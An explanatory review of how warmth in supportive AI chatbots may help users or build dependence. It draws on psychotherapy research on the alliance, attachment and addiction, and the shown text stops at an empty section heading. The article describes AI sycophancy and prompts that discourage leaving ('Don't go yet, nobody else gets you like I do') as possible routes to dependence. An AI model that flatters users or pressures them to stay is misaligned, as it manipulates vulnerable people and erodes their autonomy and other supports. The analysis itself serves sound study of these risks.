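# Telling helpful warmth from dependency-building warmth in supportive AI

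## Warmth, the therapeutic alliance and dependence: the basic terms

Supportive AI is any AI system that people use for emotional support, including therapy chatbots, companion apps and general assistants. These systems often respond warmly, and psychotherapy researchers have long considered warmth a likely reason that therapy works. Warmth may also make a system hard to stop using. Researchers need clearly defined, measurable concepts to find out whether a particular system helps its users, makes them dependent or does both. Most of the terms for these concepts come from psychotherapy.

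Suppose a woman who has just separated from her husband talks to an AI assistant for forty minutes every night. Over six weeks her sleep improves and her score on a depression questionnaire drops from 16 to 10. Then the service goes down for an evening. She reloads the page every few minutes, cries, and lies awake until three.

We can't tell from her better score and her bad evening whether the assistant's warmth helped her, made her dependent, or did both. She might have felt better after six weeks anyway. If the assistant did help, the useful part may have been its advice about sleep or the habit of putting the day into words, and the kind tone may have added nothing. A patient whose therapist cancels at short notice may also have a bad evening, and few people would call the therapy harmful for that reason. But her nights without the assistant may now be worse than they were before she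 started using it, because she has stopped ringing her sister. We can't tell from her own report whether this has happened. Feeling supported is different from getting better, a distinction Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026) make in the title of *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*. To judge the warmth, we would need to know how she would have fared with an equally useful but cooler assistant, and how she would be some weeks after losing this one.

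In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, the share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Some of them use companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which have a "small but notable minority" of regular users in Britain (Oxford Internet Institute, *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*). Others use products that weren't designed for emotional support. Bernaerts and colleagues (2026) found people turning to ChatGPT for social and emotional support, often people already familiar with professional mental health care, and a trial that recruited only from therapy apps would miss these users.

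Warmth is conduct that conveys care, understanding and acceptance, whether or not the system feels anything. An example is "That sounds exhausting, and I can see why you dread Sundays." The definition excludes sycophancy and prompts to stay or return, which often accompany warmth. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, as when a system that has heard ten minutes of one spouse's account says, "You're right, he never deserved you." Prompts to stay or return are messages that discourage leaving, express need for the user or present the AI as uniquely understanding, such as "Don't go yet, nobody else gets you like I do." If an experiment introduces all three together and users become dependent, researchers can learn very little from it about the effect of warmth alone.

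### What different therapies share

The suspicion that a therapist's warmth helps patients goes back to an old puzzle. In *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy*, Rosenzweig (1936) observed that practitioners of every form of psychotherapy can point to cures, including those of psychoanalysis, treatment by persuasion and Christian Science. Advocates of each took their cures as proof of their own theory. But contradictory theories cannot all be true, so a cure is poor evidence for the theory behind it. Rosenzweig therefore suspected that the factors a therapist credits may not be the ones that help patients, and that the factors that do help may be much the same across therapies. The paper opens with the Dodo's ruling from *Alice in Wonderland*, "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes", and psychologists still call the claim that all therapies work equally well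 the Dodo bird verdict. Grencavage and Norcross (1990) list the common factors Rosenzweig proposed as psychological interpretation, catharsis and the therapist's personality.

Common factors are ingredients that different psychotherapies share, such as a good relationship, hope and a believable rationale. Specific factors are techniques that belong to one kind of therapy, such as the exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that teach a depressed person to test gloomy thoughts against the facts. Tschacher, Haken and Kyselo (2015) point out in *Alliance* that "common" can also mean that a factor works for quite different disorders. A factor can be common in the first sense but not the second. For example, every supportive AI on the market might be warm, but the warmth might help only lonely users.

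In *The necessary and sufficient conditions of therapeutic personality change*, the psychologist Carl Rogers (1957) argued that a relationship that meets six conditions is enough for therapy to work, and that all six are necessary. None of them is a technique. As Rogers (1959) worded them in *The Theory of Psychotherapy*, two people must be in contact. The client must be in a state of incongruence, a mismatch between self-image and actual experience that leaves the client vulnerable or anxious. The therapist must be congruent, or genuine, in the relationship, must feel unconditional positive regard for the client, and must understand the client's point of view with empathy. Finally, the client must perceive that regard and empathy, at least a little.

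Rogers also expected change to be more marked the more fully his conditions are met, except for the initial contact, which is either present or absent (Eager, 2010, *Summary and Evaluation of Carl Rogers' Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*). That makes the theory testable, since more warmth ought to bring more improvement. The theory is awkward to apply to AI because regard and empathy are things the therapist experiences, whereas the last condition concerns what the client perceives, and a chatbot can produce that perception whether or not it has the experience. If users of a system with no inner life improved just as Rogers predicted, then the therapist's feelings were never strictly necessary. A trial can measure what users perceive but not those feelings.

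The American psychiatrist Jerome Frank describes four elements of psychotherapy in *Persuasion and Healing*, his comparative study of the field. *The first session is the one that counts* (del Río Olvera, Rodríguez-Mora and colleagues, 2022) summarises them as the relationship between patient and therapist, a theory that lends the therapy credibility, a set of procedures or rituals, and a therapeutic setting. Frank called the theory a "myth", but the psychologist Bruce Wampold (2012) explains in *Humanism as a Common Factor in Psychotherapy* that this was not an insult, since he holds that an explanation helps if the patient accepts it and it leads to something the patient can do, whatever its scientific standing. A system that listens kindly but offers no explanation of the trouble and nothing to try would lack two of Frank's four elements.

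Wampold's own version is the contextual model. Wampold (2015), in *How important are the common factors in psychotherapy?*, sets out three pathways through which therapy produces benefit:

- **The real relationship.** This is the personal relationship between therapist and patient, as opposed to the professional work they do together. In it, as Giotakos (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, puts it, each is to some degree genuine and sees the other as the other is. The therapist stays caring whatever the patient discloses. Wampold regards this connection as therapeutic in itself, above all for people with little social support.
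- **Expectations.** Patients arrive with an explanation of their trouble that gives them no way out. The therapist supplies another that does, and with it hope.
- **Healthy actions.** The treatment gets the patient to do something beneficial, such as widening a social circle or taking another person's perspective.

Before any of these pathways can operate, patient and therapist must form an initial bond, and patients decide quickly whether to trust the therapist. In the third pathway, coping with a problem gives patients a sense of mastery, but only if they believe they did it through their own efforts. Wampold warns that clients who credit their relief to an outside source are likely to relapse. The woman in the opening case might well praise the assistant for getting her through the month, which would be worrying in Wampold's terms.

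The rival to the contextual model is the medical model, in which specific techniques treat specific disorders and the relationship matters much less. Blease and Kelley (2018), in *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions*, compare the two models and point out that common factors need a credible technique to work through, because patient and therapist cannot build hope or agreement without one. They also caution that no direct evidence shows that common or specific factors cause change. Del Río Olvera and colleagues likewise treat the dispute as open. The contextual model therefore gives good reason to test warmth in supportive AI, but not to assume the result.

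### Bond, goal and task

The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship in therapy, and it includes more than warmth. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) extended the idea from psychoanalysis to all therapy by dividing it into agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and an emotional bond. In one of Bordin's examples, a therapist gives a patient a form for recording, every day, when he gave in to people and when he stood up for himself. The goal might be for him to be able to refuse unreasonable requests at work. The task is the daily record, and the bond is what lets him write down truthfully, for example, that he apologised to a colleague who had insulted him.

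The parts of the alliance depend on one another. Bordin thought that a task helps only if the therapist can tie it vividly to what the patient feels is wrong and wants to change. Horvath and Marx add that in a strong alliance both sides value the goals and each accepts responsibility for a share of the tasks. By that standard, the woman and her assistant may have almost no alliance. She likes it and confides in it, but they have agreed on no goal beyond getting through tonight, and she has nothing to do between conversations. They would still score high on a questionnaire that covered only the bond.

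Bordin also distinguished kinds of bond, contrasting the caretaker with the consultant. Psychoanalysis and behaviour therapy both have a strong take-charge element, while Rogers's client-centred therapy leaves more responsibility with the client. Bordin expected the strength of an alliance to matter more for outcome than its kind. That may be true of improvement but not of dependence, because a user whose assistant takes charge every evening gets less practice at managing her evenings herself.

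### Dependence and the things that resemble it

Dependence is a need for continued access that outlasts or exceeds the benefit. The signs are that a person becomes distressed at losing access, neglects alternatives and surrenders their own judgement. People use the word much more loosely in everyday speech. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey in which 39% of US chatbot users said they were growing overly dependent on these tools for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Some of them have presumably surrendered judgement, while others may only feel guilty about how often they ask. The question also covered only dependence for answers, not for comfort. Therapy researchers can measure how dependent a patient feels on a therapist or treatment with the Care Dependency Questionnaire, but it is easy to measure the wrong thing even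 with a good instrument.

Frequent use is the thing most likely to be mistaken for dependence, because every company has logs of it. A man whose wife has died talks to an assistant for two hours a night through the first month, then for ten minutes, then forgets about it. Another man opens the same assistant once a week, always to ask whether he may say no to his mother, and he no longer decides that without it. A company judging by its logs would flag the widower, although the second man is the one who has handed over his judgement. Nor could the company use the logs to tell the widower in week three from someone who will still be talking to the assistant every night in two years.

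Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular figure whose presence is comforting and whose loss is distressing. A retired teacher might name her companion app, say good morning to it, and grieve if the company closed it, but still play bridge on Tuesdays and spend a fortnight at her son's house without opening the app. Her grief alone probably shouldn't count as dependence, since people also grieve for dogs and good neighbours, but a scale that measured only distress at loss would classify her as dependent. Giving up bridge to stay at home with the app would be a better sign of dependence, because her attachment would then have started to do her some harm.

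Trust, the belief that a source is reliable or well disposed, is also distinct from dependence. Someone with health anxiety may think chatbots are unreliable and still ask one forty times in an evening whether a mole looks dangerous. Trust without dependence is harder to identify. For example, a user may leave her sister's angry message unanswered because the assistant suggested it and its last dozen suggestions turned out well. A good record is a sensible reason to take advice. She has stopped using her own judgement only if she would follow a plainly bad suggestion just as readily, and neither she nor anyone else can tell whether she would as long as all the suggestions are good.

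People can also rely on something simply because it is useful. People who wear glasses need them every day and see badly without them, but this doesn't worry opticians because the need matches the benefit. A man with recurrent depression might find that his mood stays level while he talks to an assistant each evening and sinks when he stops. He may be like the person with glasses, or the conversations may have displaced the walking group that used to keep him well. The useful comparison is between his mood after stopping and what it would have been had he never started. If he sinks back to that level, he has lost a benefit that lasted only as long as his access did. If he sinks below it and stays there, his use of the assistant has created a lasting need. He lacks a durable gain in both cases, meaning improvement that remains after access ends.

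### The vocabulary of trials

One person cannot both use an assistant for six weeks and go without it, so researchers compare groups of people. Randomisation assigns people to groups by chance, so that apart from the feature under test the groups are alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. The control group goes without that feature. Its members may be put on a waiting list or given a credible alternative, such as an equally capable but less warm assistant. A control group that gets such an alternative is called an active control.

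Say that 100 people use a warm assistant and 100 a cooler one, and that their average depression scores at the end are 9.0 and 10.5. Whether 1.5 points is a lot depends on how widely scores vary, and the standard deviation (SD) measures that: it is, roughly, the typical distance of one person's score from the average. Dividing the difference by the SD gives an effect size. With an SD of 5 points, the effect here is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 SD, and researchers can set that figure beside the result of a trial with a different questionnaire. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. In this example the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.58 SD, so the data fit a negligible benefit about as well as a substantial one. (If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect.)

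A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* (Bo, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis in which the alliance and the outcome of therapy correlate at about 0.28. A correlation alone does not show what causes what. Patients may improve because they get on well with their therapist, or get on well with their therapist because they are already improving. A mediator is a variable through which a treatment is thought to work. If a warm assistant makes people less lonely, and being less lonely eases their depression, then loneliness is a mediator of the warmth's effect.

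## How warmth could help and how it could create dependence

Warmth might both ease a person's depression and make them dependent, each in several ways. Both effects often begin when someone in distress opens an assistant and feels a little better. What follows depends on what the person does next and comes to expect of other people.

### Routes to benefit

People leave out the embarrassing parts of a story when they expect the listener to judge them. A man who tells his doctor that he sleeps badly may not mention the bottle of wine he drinks every evening, so the doctor advises him about caffeine and nothing improves. He is more likely to mention the wine to a listener who seems safe. An understanding listener can also help him work out what he feels. In Barrett-Lennard's empathy cycle, which *A Neural Model of Empathic States in Attachment-Based Psychotherapy* summarises, the therapist's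 understanding guides the client towards a more accurate account of his inner experience. AI may have an advantage here, because users disclose more when they needn't worry about a companion being annoyed or judgemental, as Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *How AI Companionship Develops*. But disclosure helps only if something useful follows, and the man will sleep no better if an assistant learns about the wine and offers only sympathy.

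Trust can get people to attempt things they would rather avoid. Suppose a woman has not driven since a crash. A sensible first task is to sit in the parked car for ten minutes with the engine running, which will frighten her and bring no immediate reward. She may try it if she believes that whoever suggested it understands her fear and has a good reason for asking. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, set therapists five tasks, and the first is to give the patient a secure base, meaning a trusted companion's support and encouragement. According to *Bowlby's five therapeutic tasks*, the others depend on it, including the uncomfortable work of examining what the patient expects from the important people in their life. As in Bordin's alliance, there must be a task as well as trust.

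Acceptance may reduce shame. People hide what they are ashamed of because they expect rejection, so they never find out whether they were right. If a mother admits that she screamed at her small son and the listener stays kind, she learns that at least one listener didn't reject her. Mikulincer and Shaver (2020), in *Enhancing the "Broaden and Build" Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood*, describe how people come to see themselves as valuable and lovable because others have valued and loved them. It is less clear that an AI can have this effect, because a system that accepts everybody gives the mother little evidence about how her friends would react. Acceptance doesn't require agreement, so the assistant can treat her as a decent person and still tell her that the screaming probably frightened her son.

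Support may also reduce a person's later need for it. Bowlby thought a good attachment figure, such as a parent, partner or therapist, does two jobs. As a safe haven, they comfort and protect the person in a crisis. As a secure base, they encourage the person to go off and do things, and remain available if needed. Mikulincer and Shaver summarize what a secure person has learned as a short script: if I get into difficulty, I can go to someone, who will probably respond, and I will feel better and can get back to what I was doing. Someone who knows this script well can take risks and make mistakes. They may also be able to calm down by remembering the supportive person instead of calling them.

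Laboratory experiments give this idea some support. In one that Mikulincer and Shaver review, people did better on a creative problem after implicit exposure to the name of someone who makes them feel secure than after exposure to other names. Such effects disappear when the session ends, but repeating the exposure over one or more weeks has produced benefits that last for days. Longer-lasting change seems possible in therapy. Patients who became less insecure during group therapy also improved in well-being and functioning up to 12 months afterwards, though recovery may have made them feel more secure.

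The separated woman who talks to her assistant every night has found a safe haven. She has a secure base only if, once comforted, she rings her sister or gets through a bad night by remembering what helped her through the last one. Szondy and Fazekas (2024) write in *Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health* that in successful therapy, the patient's security generalises to other relationships. They leave open whether this can happen when the therapist is a robot.

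### Routes to dependence

Some dependence may begin with relief. If talking to an assistant stops a wave of panic within five minutes, the user becomes more likely to open it during the next one. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means that people repeat an action because it ends something unpleasant. It can be harmless, as when people learn to take aspirin for headaches. But a user who always opens the assistant never learns that the panic would have passed by itself in twenty minutes, or that a walk would have shortened it, so the assistant seems more necessary each time it works.

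Addiction researchers have a more elaborate version called opponent-process theory. A drug first produces a pleasant state, and the body then produces an unpleasant one to restore balance. With repetition the unpleasant state grows stronger and lasts longer, until the person takes the drug mainly to escape it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) accept that many people take drugs to relieve withdrawal or other distress, but they doubt that this is the main problem. Many people relapse months after their withdrawal symptoms have gone, and cocaine can be addictive although its withdrawal is fairly mild.

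Robinson and Berridge's theory separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The theory grew out of an unexpected result in their laboratory. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips normally when experimenters put something sweet in their mouths. They had lost the drive to seek food but not the pleasure of tasting it. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to anything associated with the drug. Wanting then grows out of proportion to liking, and the sensitivity can last for years.

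In Robinson and Berridge's theory, wanting can grow without liking fading. People often summarise the theory as "wanting grows while liking fades", and Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their original 1993 paper showed a moderate decline in liking. They cite a ten-year study in which drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. A user who still enjoys every conversation with an assistant could therefore be developing the same problem. Researchers also can't rely entirely on what users report about their own wanting. In one experiment, cocaine users kept choosing a button that gave a very low dose over one that gave salt water, while insisting that both were worthless and that they pressed them equally.

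It is uncertain how far any of this applies to conversation. Robinson and Berridge devised the theory for drugs and now think it may also explain some people's compulsive gambling, eating and sexual behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, report signs of a split between liking and wanting over four weeks of AI use. But they did not measure sensitisation in the brain, and habit or loneliness might produce the same ratings.

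Dependence can also grow because other sources of help lose value. According to interdependence theory, a social-psychological account of close relationships, people depend more on a relationship when their alternatives seem less attractive. People in relationships also tend to devalue the alternatives, which psychologists call the derogation effect. Johnson and Rusbult (1989), in *Resisting Temptation*, found that people who stayed with their partners came to see their alternatives as less attractive over time, while those who left came to see them as more attractive. In a second study, which imitated a computer dating service, the most committed participants devalued potential partners most when those partners were extremely attractive and the participants had to judge them personally. Petit describes two possible explanations: people may deliberately talk themselves out of the attraction,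 or they may devalue the alternatives without noticing.

Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018), in *Patients' care dependency in mental health care*, suggest that something similar happens in therapy. Patients who have a professional to talk to may come to place less value on support from friends and family, or on their own ability to cope, although the researchers found only a weak correlation between seeing no alternatives and reporting little social support. The separated woman's sister takes a day to reply and sometimes wants to talk about her own children. Compared with an assistant that answers in seconds and doesn't need to talk about its own life, she may start to seem like a poor listener, and if the two women talk less often, she has fewer chances to show otherwise. This can happen even if the assistant gets no better. Rusbult (1983) found that people whose partners eventually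 left them had gained relatively little satisfaction from the relationship, yet their alternatives had worsened and they had kept investing heavily, a pattern Rusbult called entrapment.

Finally, people may hand over their judgement. Berk and Parker (2009), in *The elephant on the couch*, an editorial on the side effects of psychotherapy, describe how patients can lose "self-mastery", the capacity to make their own decisions. Patients may defer to the therapist in the session, or decide everything at home by asking themselves what the therapist would think. Either way, they make fewer mistakes and learn less from them. This can happen without any craving. Someone who asks an assistant to word every difficult email may feel no urge to talk to it, but after a year she may be unable to write one herself.

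Berk and Parker find some support in the Cambridge–Somerville study, in which 650 boys at risk of delinquency either received counselling and support from case workers or served as controls. Up to 17 years later, the counselled boys tended to have been in court more often, and those with the most visits had fared worst. Perhaps the boys would have learned more by running their own lives. But as Berk and Parker acknowledge, the counsellors may have visited the most troubled boys most often. The same problem arises whenever researchers find that the heaviest users of an assistant are the unhappiest.

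### What "warm AI" usually includes

Anyone who wants to know which features of an assistant feed which of these routes has to take the assistant apart first. An assistant that people call warm usually offers several of the following at once:

- Accurate empathy: recognising what the user feels and putting it correctly into words, such as "You sound less angry than let down."
- Positive regard: kindness that does not depend on what the user confesses.
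- Validation: telling the user that a feeling makes sense in the circumstances. An assistant can validate a fear of flying without suggesting that the plane will crash.
- Agreement: endorsing the user's version of events or plans. This is harmless when the user is right, but it can turn into sycophancy.
- Self-disclosure: statements about the system's own supposed feelings or past, such as "I get lonely on Sundays too." It is one form of relationship-seeking, AI behaviour that invites a personal bond. Kirk and colleagues also count humour, simulated emotion and signals of interpersonal investment.
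- Memory: bringing up what the user said last week. Users don't have to repeat themselves and may feel known, but they would have to start again if they switched to another assistant or to a person.
- Constant availability: an answer at any hour, at little or no cost.
- Prompts to stay or return: messages such as "Leaving already? I was just starting to understand you."

In the strict sense, only accurate empathy, positive regard and validation are warmth. Perfect memory and all-night availability are separate features, because a curt system could have both.

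An assistant's availability may affect dependence more than it seems to. Robinson and Berridge note that flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to have one. A patient who sees a therapist on Tuesdays also has to wait between appointments, but a user with an assistant on her phone doesn't. If the same pattern holds for conversation, an assistant that is always available could cause more craving than one that behaves the same way but is available only once a week. Constant availability might also help someone through a crisis at three in the morning.

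### Could one mechanism produce both?

The bond that comforts people may also be what makes them dependent, in which case no designer could keep the comfort and remove the dependence. Attachment theory gives a good reason to think so. Szondy and Fazekas list five marks of an attachment bond with a therapist: the client seeks closeness, finds comfort when distressed, feels secure enough to explore, becomes anxious when the therapist is unavailable, and sees the therapist as stronger and wiser. The list includes both security and separation anxiety, and it is hard to imagine being deeply reassured by someone's presence without minding their absence.

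Berk and Parker write that "some degree of dependence is necessary" for the common factors in therapy to work. A patient who needs nothing from a therapist has little reason to confide in one or to attempt an unpleasant task. Geurtzen and colleagues likewise suggest that dependent patients may be more open to a therapist's ideas, which would give the therapist more influence. But Berk and Parker also warn that dependence can undermine self-mastery, even early in therapy, and that the risk grows as therapy continues. If some dependence is necessary, a designer who makes an assistant cool enough to prevent it will also make the assistant less helpful.

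One reply is that Berk and Parker use "dependence" broadly. Relying on a therapist during a crisis may be like needing glasses, in that the need matches the benefit. Their dilemma then becomes whether the person grows self-reliant over time or keeps relying on the therapist.

Research on couples suggests that warmth can lead to self-reliance. *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007) reports two studies in which people whose partners accepted their need for support were less dependent and functioned more independently. The studies used couples' reports, laboratory observation, experimental changes to the help partners gave, and a six-month follow-up. This is some of the best evidence against a simple trade-off between comfort and independence. It applies imperfectly to AI because an assistant doesn't force anyone to practise managing alone, whereas even a very accepting partner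 gets tired, wants something in return and goes to work.

Some therapies also seem to help without much attachment. Szondy and Fazekas note that many approaches don't need it and that therapy is often too short for a full attachment to form. Berk and Parker themselves expect less dependency from cognitive behavioural therapy and interpersonal therapy, because these follow a plan and usually have a time limit. They offer no data for this, but if they are right, the trade-off differs between therapies.

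### Could different ingredients be responsible?

Another possibility is that empathy, regard and validation produce the benefit while other parts of the bundle produce the dependence. We could then keep the former and drop the latter. This would also affect how we describe the harm. Green (2011), in *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, proposed adding psychological dependence, misdiagnosis and sexual abuse to a list of therapy's adverse effects. Denman replied that misdiagnosis and abuse don't belong there because the term covers only harm from treatment that is correctly prescribed and given. By that standard, dependence that arises from accurate empathy is an adverse effect of warmth, while dependence that arises from a plea like "Don't go yet" is closer to misconduct.

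Patients' descriptions of bad therapists suggest that a therapist can create dependence by taking control, without being too kind. Psychotherapy researchers writing in Medical Xpress (2014) describe a questionnaire for people who had left therapy or had stayed in it and got worse. The most common harmful style was the therapist without empathy or respect, and the controlling therapist who encouraged dependency was a separate style. However, some controlling therapists may also be charming, and the evidence comes from patients' recollections, not an experiment.

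Geurtzen and colleagues found a similar hint when they wrote a questionnaire to measure patients' emotional dependency on their therapists. The answers of 742 patients suggested that it measured both an ordinary bond, with statements like "My therapist really understands me," and a need for contact, with statements about dreading the end of treatment. A patient can have the bond without much need for contact, but the two correlated substantially (0.58), so a close bond may still lead to that need.

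Research on liking and wanting shows that pleasure and compulsion have partly separate causes in the brain. Robinson and Berridge report that rats find a cue more attractive when food follows it only half the time than when food always follows. An app that sends affectionate messages at unpredictable moments might therefore strengthen the urge to check it without making the conversations more comforting.

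The explanation's weakness is that it assumes the ingredients work independently. Berk and Parker warn that an overly consoling therapist may encourage dependency and helplessness, and consolation is surely part of warmth. Ingredients may also change each other's effects. In *Social support is a balancing act*, Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues (2022) asked 326 newlyweds how their partners supported them. Support for personal goals predicted a fall in attachment anxiety, the worry that others won't respond when needed, but only among people whose partners also gave plenty of reassurance. If assistants work the same way, researchers who tested encouragement without reassurance would wrongly conclude that encouragement is useless. Self-disclosure might likewise matter much more in a system that remembers than in one that forgets everything.

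### Could it depend on the dose, the duration or the person?

The same ingredient may also help one person and harm another, or help for a month and harm after a year. Berk and Parker report this kind of variation between patients in bipolar disorder, where CBT helped people who had had few episodes of illness, but those with more than 12 previous episodes got worse. A harmful ingredient in CBT is an unlikely explanation, since the same therapy helped the first group.

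Berk and Parker apply the same reasoning to dependence. They think the risk grows with time, "irrespective of how therapeutic the therapy", and is higher for people with a dependent personality style, few social supports or a chronic, disabling condition. An assistant may also help these people the most, at least at first. Differences between people are just as important in addiction, where, according to Robinson and Berridge, only 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted. The pattern of use matters as well as the amount. Rats that took cocaine in bursts with pauses showed more addiction-like behaviour than rats with continuous access for six hours or more a day. If conversation is similar, total hours of use would be a poor measure of dose.

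Attachment history could also determine whether a user benefits. Mikulincer and Shaver review evidence that people who are insecure with other people tend to be insecure with God and with their pets, and that secure people benefit more from both. They explain that a human partner can prove an insecure person's fears wrong by responding well, whereas a symbolic figure can't respond, so the person sees their own fears in it. An assistant falls in between. It responds, often more patiently than a person would, but an insecure user may decide that its kindness doesn't count because a company programmed it. The conversations might then give that user temporary relief without lasting security.

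This explanation can fit almost any result. Someone can always suggest that a trial found no effect of warmth because the dose was too low, or found harm because the users were unusually lonely. If researchers test enough subgroups, a few will show benefit or harm by chance. The explanation is useful only if researchers state beforehand which users, how much use or how long a period should change the effect of warmth, and in which direction.

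### What each explanation predicts

Suppose researchers compare a cool assistant with an equally capable one that has the full set of warm features, and the warm one brings both more improvement and more dependence. All three explanations are consistent with this result, because the warm assistant has every feature and the average combines every kind of user. The result therefore wouldn't prove that improvement and dependence always go together, though many people would take it that way. To separate the explanations, the researchers would also need to test a version that keeps the empathy, regard and validation but drops the other features, and to follow people after their access ends.

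They could also be misled by finding that the users who improve most become most dependent. The one-mechanism explanation predicts this pattern, but other mechanisms could produce it too, because people who start out in the worst distress have the most room to improve and the most reason to rely on an assistant.

An average of zero can be misleading too. If warmth lowers the depression scores of 80 users by 2 points each and raises those of 20 others by 8 points each, the average change across all 100 is zero. In a simple trial, that result would count against warmth, even though warmth had slightly helped most users and seriously hurt the others.

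Each explanation could be partly true. For example, prompts to return might harm nearly everyone, while constant availability might harm only people with nobody else to call. The table shows the effects we would expect from each explanation if it alone were true, compared with the cool assistant.

| Explanation | Symptoms during access | Dependence | Life after access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism produces both | Warmth brings improvement. Any change that weakens the bond also reduces the benefit. | It rises with the benefit, even when the assistant offers only empathy, regard and validation. | Users of the warm assistant miss it more, and those who gained most through the bond struggle most. Their symptom gains may last or fade. |
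| Separable ingredients produce them | Empathy, regard and validation bring improvement with or without the rest of the bundle. | It rises with other ingredients, such as prompts to return, and stays near the cool assistant's level without them. | Users who had only the helpful ingredients cope well. Users who had the whole bundle cope worse, even if their symptoms improved as much. |
| The effect varies with dose, duration or person | Warmth helps some users, or helps up to a point. The average may be close to zero. | It is concentrated in groups that researchers can name beforehand, such as long-term users or people with few other supports. | Lower-risk users keep their gains. Higher-risk users may end up worse off than if they had never had access. |

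## What psychotherapy trials show about warmth and the alliance

Each of these explanations assumes that warmth can improve people's symptoms. Psychotherapy researchers have studied this for decades, but mostly indirectly, by measuring the alliance in ordinary therapy and checking whether patients with a stronger alliance do better. Only a few have deliberately made some practitioners warmer than others.

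### How strong the link is

Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 independent studies with more than 30,000 patients. In each study, researchers compared ratings of the alliance made during therapy with how patients were doing at the end. The average correlation was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). Only 2% of the correlations were negative, and the team found no sign that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished.

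With a correlation of 0.278, a patient whose alliance is one SD better than average can expect an outcome 0.278 SD better than average. On a depression questionnaire with an SD of 5 points, that is 1.4 points. If alliance ratings and outcomes both follow a bell curve, about 59 in 100 patients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with 41 in 100 patients with a below-average alliance.

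Researchers often square the correlation to get the share of variance in outcomes associated with the alliance, which here is about 8%. Knowing the alliance ratings would therefore make predictions of outcomes slightly more accurate. If outcomes have an SD of 5 points, the prediction errors would have an SD of about 4.8. The 8% is not the share of each patient's recovery that the alliance produced.

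The team also converts the correlation into a difference of 0.58 SD. Nobody assigned these patients to a strong or a weak alliance, so this difference is not a treatment effect, though it is easy to misread as one.

Even so, 8% is a lot by the standards of psychotherapy research. Bo and colleagues report that in most meta-analyses, having therapy rather than waiting for it accounts for only about 20% of the variance in outcome. They put the alliance at 5%, differences between therapists at 5 to 9%, and the choice between one treatment and another at no more than 1%. These figures don't establish that the relationship matters more than the technique, because the alliance figure is only a correlation, whereas the figures for treatments come from randomised trials. Bo and colleagues also suspect that dividing up the variance is "probably an illusion", because the factors affect one another.

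Results also vary widely between studies around this average. In Flückiger and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.26 for depression but only 0.14 for substance use disorders and 0.15 for eating disorders. The studies used 39 different alliance questionnaires, and even the best-established ones overlap by less than half. Some questions are close to warmth, such as whether the therapist seems "genuinely concerned for my welfare". Others are about whether patient and therapist agree on what to work on, which they could do even if the therapist were brisk and rather cold.

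Empathy is closer to warmth than the alliance as a whole is. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness*, a 2018 meta-analysis of 53 studies, reports that patients who see their therapists as empathic tend to have stronger alliances. Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024) report in *Psychotherapy Works* that empathy correlates with outcome about as well as the alliance does. But a correlation with empathy has the same weakness as a correlation with the alliance.

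### Why the link may not be causal

Early improvement can make people like their therapist. A man who has slept badly for months gets a sleep schedule in his first session and sleeps through the night that week. By the third session he thinks his therapist is wonderful, and he goes on to recover. His high alliance rating would predict his recovery even if the schedule alone caused it. This is a serious possibility because patients who respond early tend to finish well. One meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.40 between early response and final outcome, higher than the correlation between alliance and outcome.

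If improvement raises alliance ratings, then ratings from late in therapy should predict outcome better than early ones, because patients have improved more by then. They do, with a correlation of 0.30 for late ratings and 0.22 for ratings from the first five sessions. Flückiger and colleagues offer a different explanation, that two measurements taken close together usually agree better than two taken far apart. The early figure is safer to quote, although a patient can improve a good deal in five sessions.

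Some people also form bonds easily and recover easily. A woman with loyal friends and a steady job may get on well with most people, including therapists, and she might recover from depression fairly quickly even with a therapist she disliked. Or a patient may give generous ratings on questionnaires, both to the therapist and to her own progress. Generous rating can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation between alliance and outcome is still 0.22 when outside observers rate the alliance.

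Researchers can try to remove such influences statistically. In 66 of the studies, they calculated the correlation with and without adjusting for factors such as how ill patients were at the start and how much they improved early on. Adjusting reduced the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, which counts against the idea that the alliance is just a by-product of mild illness or early progress. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and few measure how easily a patient makes friends.

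### Better tests of cause and effect

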